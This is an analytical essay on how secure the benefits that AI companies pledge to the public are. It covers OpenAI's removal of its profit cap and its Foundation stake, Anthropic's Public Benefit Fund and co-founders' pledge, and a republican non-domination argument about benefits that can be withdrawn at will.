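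## What happened to OpenAI's profit cap?

In 2019, OpenAI limited what its investors could earn and pledged everything above the limit to a charity. Few AI companies have offered the public as large a share of a windfall, meaning profits large enough to make up a noticeable share of world output. OpenAI removed the limit in October 2025, before it had earned enough for the charity to receive anything from the pledge.

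### A company inside a charity

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit corporation registered in Delaware. Its founding certificate stated that its technology would benefit the public and that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". This gave OpenAI's assets a charitable purpose, which American states can enforce, though it gave no member of the public a share of anything.

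By 2019 OpenAI's leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a company that the non-profit would control. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and any excess would belong to the non-profit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. TechCrunch noted that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the non-profit got anything, and reported worries that OpenAI might end up no different from other AI start-ups.

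Even a cap as high as 100 times could matter, because OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. Under the pledge, the charity would get most of the returns if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, but nothing if it was only an ordinary success.

OpenAI also protected the arrangement from its investors. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts. Investors signed papers that put the duty to OpenAI's Charter ahead of their returns.

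The announcement gave much less protection against OpenAI itself. OpenAI said it was committed "legally and personally" to its mission, but added that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". The cap was part of the implementation, so anyone who read the whole announcement could tell that it might not last.

### How the cap changed

The 100-fold limit is the best-known figure, but it applied only to the first round of investors. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later caps to be lower. According to Fortune (2019), Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the 100-fold limit did not apply to OpenAI's most important backer.

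The cap may also have been due to rise. A post titled *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that it would increase by 20% a year from 2025, and notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. If the increases compounded, a 100-fold cap would reach 619-fold after ten years and pass 1,000-fold after 13. OpenAI could still have described its investors' profits as capped, while the amount investors could collect before the charity received its share kept growing.

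In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to go further and turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Everyone would hold ordinary shares, with no profit cap. The charity would also receive shares but would no longer control the business.

OpenAI dropped part of this plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and announced that the charity would stay in control. It still planned to remove the cap. Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. That September, Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the charity's stake would be worth more than $100 billion and that the new structure would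 let OpenAI raise the capital it needed.

OpenAI completed the deal on 28 October 2025. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the stake at about $130 billion but did not mention the cap it replaced. Microsoft got 27%, worth around $135 billion (Fortune, 2025). Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* reports that the Foundation will receive more shares if the company's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

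### What the charity exchanged

Suppose, to simplify, that investors put in $1 billion in total, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and that nobody else has a claim on the returns. Under the cap, the investors receive the first $100 billion and the charity receives the rest. With a 26% stake, the charity receives 26% of all returns, starting with the first dollar.

| Total returns | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share with a 26% stake |
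|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Nothing | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

If *R* is the total returns in billions of dollars, the charity gets *R* − 100 under the cap and 0.26*R* with the stake. The two are equal when *R* is about 135. The stake is worth more below that point, and above it the charity gets 74 cents less of each extra dollar than it would have under the cap.

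The cap could be the better asset even if a windfall was unlikely. Suppose total returns will be either $50 billion or $1 trillion. The cap has the higher expected value if the chance of $1 trillion is greater than about 2%. But at 2%, the charity would have a 98% chance of getting nothing from the cap, so a charity that wants to pay for medical research now might sensibly prefer the shares.

For people exposed to AI's risks, the value of the money depends on the circumstances in which it would arrive. Trillion-dollar returns are most likely if AI has taken over much of human work, and people who have lost their wages would then need a share more than they do now. The cap would have paid most in that case, while the stake pays something in almost any case where OpenAI survives.

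The real crossing point is not public because it depends on the terms of private agreements: how much each investor put in, the cap each one negotiated, what employees were owed and whether the caps would rise. After ten of the reported 20% increases, the investors in the example would take the first $619 billion, and the two arrangements would pay the charity the same amount at a total return of about $837 billion. Under the caps, the charity would get $381 billion of a $1 trillion return instead of $900 billion. The stake would still pay it less, but the difference would be much smaller than if the cap had stayed at 100-fold.

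The Foundation's 26% stake could also change. If OpenAI issues new shares to raise money, the stake shrinks unless the Foundation buys some of them. The extra shares after 15 years could increase it again.

### Who could enforce the old terms?

When a charity serves all of humanity, no individual beneficiary can sue for a share. American law instead makes the state responsible for enforcing the charity's obligations. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, and Delaware's has similar authority over charities incorporated there, so both had power over OpenAI.

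In principle, the non-profit could also claim the excess, but its board controlled the company that would have owed the money. If the board agreed to swap the claim for something else, it was very unlikely to sue over its own decision. The two attorneys general were the only outsiders with clear authority to object. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers opposed the restructuring in an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, which asked the two officials to act.

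Donors have a weaker position. American courts have traditionally refused to let a donor sue over a gift unless the donor attached terms to it or kept some right in the property. A donor to OpenAI would therefore have to show that the money came with conditions and that OpenAI accepted them.

### What California obtained

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ended his review of the deal with a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed the day before the deal closed. He agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI accepted a list of conditions (California Attorney General, 2025).

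Most of them concern control and safety. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, through a special class of shares. On questions of safety and security, the company's board may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. The company must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the research, software and staff time the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

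The attorney general gets regular meetings with OpenAI and at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or control. The notice doesn't give the attorney general a veto, but the attorney general could use the time to go to court. Disputes about the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

The memorandum contains no profit cap. It also sets no minimum for the Foundation's spending and no limit on how much of its stake the Foundation may sell. Bonta relied on OpenAI's information and on its representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the charity. Many of the same people could be on both sides of that deal, since the memorandum requires only two of the Foundation's directors to stay off the company's board, and one of them only after a year.

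The first condition on the list keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, and the preamble praises the jobs OpenAI brings to the state. An attorney general who acts for Californians has good reason to ask for that, but it does nothing for a herder in Kenya, whom OpenAI's mission is also meant to benefit.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, arguing that his dealings with Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had created a charitable trust and that they had broken it by turning OpenAI into a business. He asked the court to reverse the restructuring and order $150 billion in damages, which would have gone to a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations came without conditions, according to The Decoder (2026), and that OpenAI had to restructure to keep up with Google DeepMind.

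The court dismissed Musk's claims without deciding their merits. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

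The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

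OpenAI therefore won without a ruling on whether the restructuring was lawful or whether donors can enforce a charity's purpose. The case does show that a pledge about distant profits can be hard to enforce in time. A donor who sued in 2021, when the cap was still in place and the profits were far off, could have shown little harm, but a donor who waits for the harm may miss the deadline. Musk's complaint was about OpenAI's whole shift toward business, so a claim about the cap alone might have had a later deadline. California's attorney general has more time, because the state's Government Code allows ten years for actions to enforce a charitable trust.

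### A withdrawn pledge or a better one?

Critics of the restructuring say OpenAI promised the public nearly all of an enormous fortune while it was hypothetical, then withdrew the promise when the fortune began to look real. The valuation gives them some support. If 26% of OpenAI was worth $130 billion, the whole company was worth about $500 billion. An ordinary shareholding bought when the company was worth less than $5 billion would have grown 100-fold by then, ignoring dilution from later share issues. Early investors could now expect to reach the cap. A pledge that rests on reputation is also most fragile at this point, because keeping it means giving up the most money.

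In its defence, OpenAI says the old pledge left the charity with almost nothing to spend. Most of the staff had moved to the new company by March 2019, and the non-profit had only about $14 million at the start of 2025, according to its tax filing. Taylor argues that the Foundation now has a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives", and that its stake will grow with the company. Investors might also have refused to keep paying for OpenAI's computers under a cap, which might have left no profit above the cap for the charity to claim.

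These are good reasons for the charity to want some of its money early, but they don't show that a 26% stake was fair compensation for what it gave up. For example, the charity could have taken a smaller stake and kept part of its claim on very large returns. The extra shares after 15 years show that OpenAI could write a term that rewards the charity for extreme success. Outsiders can't check whether those shares make up for the lost excess without seeing the investors' private terms.

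OpenAI also stresses that the charity still controls the company. That is an improvement on the December 2024 plan, and the attorneys general deserve some of the credit. But the charity already had control in 2019, so keeping it cannot count as compensation for losing the cap.

It is harder to say that OpenAI broke a promise, because it had warned from the beginning that the structure might change, so nobody should have expected the public to receive 90% of a trillion dollars.

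### What the Foundation has paid out

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which showed $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. Nearly all of this is paper wealth, which the Foundation has to sell or borrow against before it can make large grants.

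The OpenAI Foundation's largest pledge is $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, with no deadline. In March, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026). The Foundation is therefore on schedule if approved grants count towards the target, but behind if only money paid out counts.

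The grants themselves are mostly for things that no individual can claim:

- The Foundation's first $50 million fund for American community groups paid $40.5 million to 208 organisations in December 2025. The remaining $9.5 million came in a second wave, described in the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.
- Another $50 million is going to 163 non-profits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).
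- More than $125 million will pay for scientific datasets that researchers can share, as announced by Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*.

The datasets could help patients anywhere, while the community grants reach only Americans.

Don Howard, who runs a Californian charitable foundation, called the OpenAI Foundation's early grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. The $41 million the foundation gave away in 2025 was about 0.02% of its assets at the end of that year, although it had owned most of those assets for only two months. The $1 billion approved since then is about 0.6% of the same assets. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is not a private foundation. At $1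 billion a year, the $25 billion pledge would take 25 years. The next few years will be a fairer test than the first, because a new charity needs time to hire people and find good projects.

### The five-part test, before and after

| Part of the test | The cap, 2019–2025 | The stake, since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definite content | Partly. The first round's cap was public, but other caps were private. | Yes for the shares. No for the grants, which have no required amount or date. |
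| Identified claimant | The non-profit, with the attorneys general acting for the public. | The Foundation owns the shares, but no member of the public can claim a grant. |
| Forum | State courts. | State courts, including the one named in California's memorandum. |
| Effective remedy | Untested, because there was never any excess to claim. | Stronger for protecting the shares than for getting the money spent. |
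| Terms the pledger cannot change alone | No. OpenAI kept the right to change the structure, though the attorneys general could object. | Partly. California must agree to end the memorandum, but the Foundation's board sets its own spending and may give up its controlling shares. |

The charity's position improved on this test. It once had a claim to money that might never exist, under terms its own board could trade away, and it now owns shares. Its board could still sell them too cheaply or agree to another bad exchange, and the attorneys general would again be the main safeguard.

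Neither arrangement gives the people exposed to AI's risks a guaranteed right to any benefit. They depend on the Foundation's board to decide what benefits humanity, when to pay for it and who receives it. The attorneys general could act if the board used the money for private gain, but it would be much harder for them to challenge the board for spending too slowly or on the wrong diseases.

The exchange also came after OpenAI had already exposed people to risk for years. Someone who thought in 2020 that the cap made those risks acceptable was weighing them against most of a possible windfall. By the end of 2025, that benefit had become a 26% stake held by a charity, and nobody had asked them whether they would accept the change.

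## How secure are the shares AI companies have set aside for the public?

The OpenAI Foundation is a legally separate charity that owns its shares in OpenAI. Anthropic plans to keep the public's shares inside the company. On 18 October 2026, a month before its initial public offering (IPO), it announced an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund will receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may then add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, 5% would be worth about $48 billion, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026).

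### The stockholders' vote

Anthropic gave no date for the vote. None of the six press headlines The Stochastic Parrot checked mentioned that the fund needed approval, so many readers may have thought it already had its shares. Anthropic (2026) did not mention the fund when it announced on 20 November that it had completed its IPO at $83 a share.

Stockholder approval is not an outside check, because Anthropic's seven co-founders can now provide it themselves. As part of the IPO, Anthropic issued one Class F share to a company that the co-founders own. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its registration document for the IPO, this share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. The co-founders could therefore approve or reject the fund in an ordinary vote after the IPO, whatever the other stockholders wanted.

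Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that announcing the fund before the IPO helped investors "know what they're buying". Anyone who paid $83 a share had notice that 5% or more of the company might go to the fund, so they would have a weak complaint if the board carried out the plan.

### How much could the fund grow?

The 2% steps could make the fund much larger, but Anthropic's wording allows two ways of counting them. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion. If each 50% increase is measured from the previous step, the board can add shares when the company is worth $1.5 trillion, $2.25 trillion, about $3.4 trillion and so on. If each increase is half of the original baseline, the board can add them at $1.5 trillion, $2 trillion, $2.5 trillion and so on.

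Let *m* be the company's value divided by the baseline. Rounded down, the number of steps is ln *m* / ln 1.5 on the compounding reading and (*m* − 1)/0.5 on the other. If the board grants every step, the fund's stake is 5% plus 2 percentage points per step.

| Company's value | Stake if increases compound | Stake if each is half the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the baseline | 7% | 9% |
| 5 times | 11% | 21% |
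| 10 times | 15% | 41% |
| 25 times | 19% | 101% |

The last figure is impossible, which is a reason to prefer the compounding reading, though Anthropic could also have a maximum in mind. The choice of reading matters long before that point, because the two differ by about $2.5 trillion if the baseline is the May valuation and the company grows tenfold.

Anthropic did not give the baseline in its announcement. If the baseline were twice the May valuation and Anthropic grew to ten times the May valuation, it would have reached only five times the baseline, and the stake would be 11% or 21%. It is also unclear what counts as an increase in value. If a company worth $1 trillion sells $500 billion of new shares, it is then worth $1.5 trillion, although its existing shares have not gained value. If Anthropic issued 10% more shares and gave none to the fund, the fund's 5% would shrink to about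 4.5%.

Even perfectly clear arithmetic would show only the maximum the fund might receive, because the board can choose whether to take each step. It could leave the stake at 5% while the company grew tenfold, without Anthropic breaking its word.

### A fund that the company owns

Anthropic is the sole owner of its fund, a limited liability company (LLC). Earmarking the shares for the public may make Anthropic less likely to use them for something else, but it doesn't transfer ownership. The sole owner of an LLC can normally rewrite its rules, replace its managers, or dissolve it and take back the assets. Anthropic could give up some of that power in the details of the fund's governance, which it said in October it would publish in the coming months.

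The fund would also hold Anthropic's own shares. When a subsidiary owns shares in its parent, accountants generally treat them as if the parent had bought them back, so moving them into the LLC transfers no wealth to anyone outside the company. The public gains only when shares or money leave the fund. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarizes the company's plans for stockholders as "There Will Be No Dividends". If so, the fund will have to sell shares or give them away before anyone benefits.

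A private foundation, the traditional vehicle for a large American fortune, must follow stricter rules than an LLC. A foundation with $48 billion would have to pay out about $2.4 billion a year under the 5% rule. It files a public tax return that lists its grants, and tax law forbids most business dealings between the foundation and its main donors. A state attorney general can go to court if its directors misuse the money. An LLC has no minimum payout and can keep much more private, but it gets fewer tax benefits. Anthropic can claim a deduction only when the shares reach a public charity, so for tax purposes it has not yet given them away.

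Anthropic chose an LLC so that it could switch between forms of giving. It might make large donations to established charities, or pay money directly to "specific populations", such as workers displaced by AI. Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor who called the fund more an intention than an act, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an LLC can make payments to individuals that an ordinary charity cannot. This is a good argument for an LLC, because a cheque may help someone who loses her job to AI more than a grant to a research institute would, and nobody knows yet which groups will lose most.

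But Anthropic could keep the flexibility it says it needs in choosing recipients and give up only the power to take the shares back. It could place the shares with an independent trustee who is allowed to pay charities, displaced workers or anyone else.

Mittendorf also warned that payments outside traditional charity fall into a "gray area", because it may be hard to tell how the public benefits. Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. This is the most definite limit it has set on the fund, but so far only Anthropic can enforce it.

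Gary Marcus, a retired professor and frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of "playing games" by seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. He was right that it had kept control, though outsiders can't judge its motives. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund, partly because some billionaires have been disparaging philanthropy. He advised Anthropic to support effective existing charities and said he would not get too excited until he saw evidence of what it was doing. The two reactions are compatible because a welcome announcement can still be worth much less than a transfer.

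### What the directors owe the public

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. People exposed to the risks of its models seem to count as materially affected, so the law requires the directors to consider their interests.

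Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty unless they own stock. Alone or together, the stockholders who sue must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so stockholders would need about 22,500 of them to sue. A pension fund could easily meet that requirement, but most stockholders with that much at stake would make more money if the public fund were smaller.

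A stockholder sympathetic to the fund would still struggle to win in court. Directors satisfy their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that refused the fund a 2% step to save the shares for recruiting researchers would probably meet that standard.

Public benefit corporation law is more useful for protecting a generous board from stockholders who object than for forcing a board to give. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. When Elon Musk offered far more for the company than advisers thought it was worth, its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they distrusted him with a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. Anthropic's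 directors can similarly defend giving away 5% of the company, though the law doesn't require them to.

Weiss (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, doubts the claimed advantages of such alternative business forms, including that they let the people affected hold companies to account. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. A 2% step is such a test. It would cost other stockholders little while Anthropic was small, but at ten times the May valuation each step would be worth about $193 billion.

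Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years. Anthropic (2026) has promised a public report every year. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword to the first report that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". She acknowledges a duty to give the public information, not money, but the annual report would be a natural place to publish the fund's holdings, its grants and any step that the board declined to make.

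### Who can change the terms?

Anthropic has set up an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to help keep the company to its public purpose. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic's performance and appoint their own successors. Its main power is to choose directors. According to Ortutay, it elects three of the seven directors, and stockholders elect another three in a vote that the co-founders control. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the co-founders are expected to control.

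If all seven directors voted on a 2% step, it would need four votes. Neither the trust's three directors nor the three the co-founders can elect could grant it alone, so the seventh would decide if the two groups voted opposite ways. Directors might not vote in blocs, though, because each owes duties to the company and not to whoever chose them.

The trustees can't grant a step themselves. If directors refused one, the trustees could replace some of them, but that would be a slow and drastic way to resolve a dispute over a donation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company does not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The trustees receive advance notice of certain key board actions, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and could object before the board acted.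 But Mowshowitz points out that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The trust is also a "purpose trust", which its trustees manage to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. So a displaced worker could not sue the trustees as a beneficiary for neglecting the fund.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* contrasts this arrangement with OpenAI's. Anthropic's trust exists to govern and takes no profit, while OpenAI can pass its surplus to a non-profit parent that pays for charitable projects. Anthropic's independent trust therefore has no money for the public, and the company's fund for the public is not independent.

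### The co-founders' pledge

Anthropic says it will dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. The fund's initial 5% is only a quarter of that. The rest comes from the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth and from employees' donations, which the company matches. The Stochastic Parrot notes that Anthropic did not explain who holds those shares. The 20% is therefore a total of what several groups may give, and no single fund yet holds all of it for the public.

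Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values the co-founders' pledge at $112 billion, which implies that they are worth about $140 billion together. As the title indicates, they can withdraw the pledge, so it is weaker than Dario Amodei's phrase "have pledged" suggested in January. The pledge resembles what Molina calls a commitment, which binds people only until they announce that they have changed their minds.

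The pledge has some advantages over its closest precedent, the Giving Pledge, which many signers did not fulfil in their lifetimes. Founders often keep shares to retain control of their companies. But Anthropic's Class F share carries votes and no claim on profits, so the co-founders could apparently give away most of their ordinary shares and still control 50.1% of the general vote.

Like Warren Buffett, the co-founders may get richer faster than they give money away. If the seven of them held equal parts of $140 billion, each would have $20 billion. A co-founder who gave away $2 billion at the start of a year would end it with $20.7 billion if the remaining $18 billion in shares rose by 15%.

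The value of all these donations also depends on Anthropic's share price. Canelakes reports that Anthropic will match employees' donations by up to three to one, but the match is in the same stock as the fund. Like OpenAI's old profit cap, shares pay most when displaced workers are likely to need the money most. But the fund would own shares in only one AI company, so if a rival took Anthropic's customers, the fund could lose most of its value while the people it was meant to help lost their jobs to AI.

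### Would either pledge pass the five-part test?

| Part of the test | Public Benefit Fund | Co-founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Definite content | Partly. The 5% is clear, but the baseline and the payouts are not. | Partly. The 80% is clear, but the dates and recipients are not. |
| Identified claimant | No. The LLC would hold the shares, but Anthropic owns the LLC. | No. It is unclear who would receive the money. |
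| Forum | Only for stockholders who challenge the board. | None, if the co-founders withdraw as the terms allow. |
| Effective remedy | No. Nobody outside can demand a grant or a 2% step. | No. |
| Terms the pledger cannot change alone | No. The board controls the steps, and Anthropic owns the fund. | No. The pledge is revocable. |

The OpenAI Foundation's stake is more secure than Anthropic's fund because the foundation, a separate charity, already owns the shares. Musk's promise of one share for every American child in 2027 is also more definite than Anthropic's fund.

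Anthropic would help its fund most by irrevocably transferring the 5% to a charity or trustee it does not control. The new owner could defend the shares in court, and Anthropic could no longer take them back alone. Publishing the baseline and making the 2% steps automatic would help much less without that transfer, because Anthropic could cancel even a precise formula while it owned the fund. Once the shares had an independent owner, automatic steps would add the most money, raising the guaranteed stake from 5% to at least 15% at ten times the baseline.

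The co-founders' most useful change would also be to transfer shares now. They could do this before choosing every final recipient, since an independent foundation could hold the shares while its staff looked for good projects.

Neither transfer would give an individual a right to be paid. To create one, Anthropic would have to write rules about who qualifies and for how much, and let people appeal if the fund turned them down. Such rules existed for American workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports, but they were so narrow that few workers received much.

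## Is a benefit worth less if the powerful may withdraw it at will?

Suppose the town's residents could be sure of their $3,000. The venture will succeed, the directors are honest and everyone knows they will pay, so the credibility discount is zero. The firm keeps a clause that lets its board cancel the payments for any reason, but the board will never use it, so the clause doesn't lower the payments' expected value. Political theorists who call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic and not the American party, think the residents would still have a complaint.

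### The kindly master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a group of slaves whose master mostly leaves them alone, though the law lets him whip them whenever he likes. If freedom is just the absence of interference, these slaves are fairly free, and freer than the slaves of a brutal master. A slave who stayed out of trouble by learning to read his master's moods would become freer as he got better at it. Many people find these conclusions hard to accept. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

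The historian Quentin Skinner found another idea of freedom in Roman law, which divided people into the free and those who lived under a master's power. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett have developed this idea into a modern theory of freedom as non-domination. In *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), they hold that a person is free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it. Even a kindly master has that ability, so his slaves can do as they like only with his permission.

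Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts it as interference to remove one of a person's options, penalize it, deceive the person about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. An ability to interfere is uncontrolled if only the powerful person's own will restrains it. Suppose Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only if she asks at least a day ahead. Bob can refuse her the key, but only on her terms, so he doesn't dominate her. A master's kindness doesn't give his slaves this kind of control, because they have no say in whether it lasts.

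Nobody can have complete protection from everyone else, so Pettit proposes an "eyeball test". People have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere.

### The argument against discretionary benefits

A republican could object to AI companies' pledges as follows:

1. The people exposed to AI's risks depend on the benefits that an AI company provides.
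2. The company may grant, shape or withdraw those benefits as it pleases.
3. Anyone who depends on another's uncontrolled power is dominated.
4. Therefore a discretionary benefit wrongs the exposed even as it makes them better off.

The first premise is false for most people today. A resident with a job and savings would enjoy $3,000 but could manage without it. The premise might be true for a woman who had lost her job to AI and relied on a company's fund to pay her rent. Pettit mentions workers whose skills new technology has made redundant, and wants welfare laws to stop others from exploiting them. The premise is therefore most likely to hold if AI has replaced much human work.

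Company documents support the second premise. For example, Anthropic's board can decide whether to add shares to its fund. But a company may have less freedom in practice than on paper. Pettit accepts that social norms and the prospect of being shunned can be enough to stop powerful people from using some of their powers. A company that fears a boycott is under some outside control, at least while it needs customers.

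### Is it interference to withhold a gift?

The third premise is the hardest to defend. A stranger who decides not to give me money leaves my options as they were. Lovett and Pettit consider someone whose pay rise depends on another person's deciding vote. She has a reason to defer to the voter, but that reason doesn't come from the voter having power to interfere with her. Pettit likewise doesn't count people as dominated when they defer to someone in the hope of patronage. On this definition, a company does not dominate anybody merely because it is free to keep its profits.

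Lovett took a broader view in a 2010 book, which the political scientist Robert Taylor quotes in *Donation without Domination*. On this view, people are dominated if they depend on someone who can arbitrarily withhold the means to meet their basic needs. This covers the woman who pays her rent from the fund, but not the resident with savings.

Pettit has reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Someone who desperately needs a rich benefactor will put up with petty interference rather than risk losing the help by complaining. Taylor's example is the company town that George Pullman built in Illinois in the 1880s. Pullman gave his workers houses with indoor plumbing, smallpox vaccination, free schooling and a park with a lake. He also banned alcohol, sent inspectors to check that homes were clean, restricted speech and the press, and kept rival charities out. He allowed only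 one church, which he owned, and charged so much rent that it was usually empty.

An AI company could use its payments in the same way, by cutting off anyone who sued it or campaigned for regulation. Speaking out would then carry a penalty, which is interference even under Pettit's narrower definition. The company would dominate the recipients as long as it could do this, even if it never did.

The company might reply that it penalises people only if it takes away something that was theirs, and the payments never were. Niko Kolodny would have some sympathy with this, since he holds in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that interference, unless it invades someone's body or property, must leave them worse off than they are entitled to be. The reply works for a gift that nobody expected, but it is much weaker once the company has pledged the money and people have signed leases because of it. If the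 company has told regulators that the payments are the public's share, it also cannot answer a recipient's complaint by calling the payments a favour.

### When the giver also imposes the risk

Unlike a stranger who may or may not give them money, the firm also puts the residents at risk, so it has a power over them that doesn't depend on gifts. Pettit's examples of dominating power include the power to harm others and the power to act with negligent indifference to their interests. Paying the residents doesn't reduce that power, just as giving a slave better food wouldn't reduce the master's power.

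A discretionary payment may even increase the firm's power. Residents hoping for a cheque have a reason not to ask awkward questions about safety, and those questions may be one of the few outside checks on the firm. The firm also uses the $3,000 to justify the risk. If the board can cancel the payment after residents have been exposed to the risk, it alone decides whether they get what was supposed to make the risk acceptable.

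The argument's conclusion is still too strong. A resident who gets $3,000 that can be withdrawn at will is better off than one who gets nothing, and republicans need not object to her keeping it, because non-domination is one good among several. Children benefit from having parents, who inevitably have a lot of power over them, but they also benefited when the law gave them rights against their parents.

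It is fairer to compare the same $3,000 with and without the cancellation clause. The money is worth the same either way, but with the clause the residents depend on the board's goodwill to receive it. A firm that will never use the clause loses nothing by giving it up, so if it insists on keeping the clause, the residents have a reason to doubt its promise, just as they would if it refused to pay a deposit. A benefit that the firm can withdraw may therefore do less to justify the risk, even if the sum is the same.

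### Would several benefactors be better than one?

Taylor blames the trouble with Pullman's town on monopoly rather than charity. Workers who can easily move to another employer have little to fear from any one boss, and poor people with many benefactors could leave one who bullied them. Pettit has conceded that reliance on charity may not be dominating if there are so many donors that the needy depend on none in particular. Taylor proposes that the state subsidise charities, inform people about the alternatives and stop charities from colluding.

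The AI industry is far from competitive. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026. People also can't get benefits from a rival's fund unless that fund accepts them. And competition doesn't protect people from the risk, because switching chatbots doesn't let them choose which company's accident might kill them.

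Even with several funds, the companies might together dominate people. Suppose the woman who lost her job needs $20,000 a year, and three companies' funds pay her $10,000 each. No single company can leave her with less than she needs, but any two can. Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) describes a similar case, in which a slave has three masters and it takes two of them acting together to interfere with him. If one master is ready to act and the other two are kind, Simpson says, each of the kind ones dominates the slave, because either could change his mind. Similarly, once one fund has stopped paying the woman, either of the others could leave her with less than she needs by stopping too.

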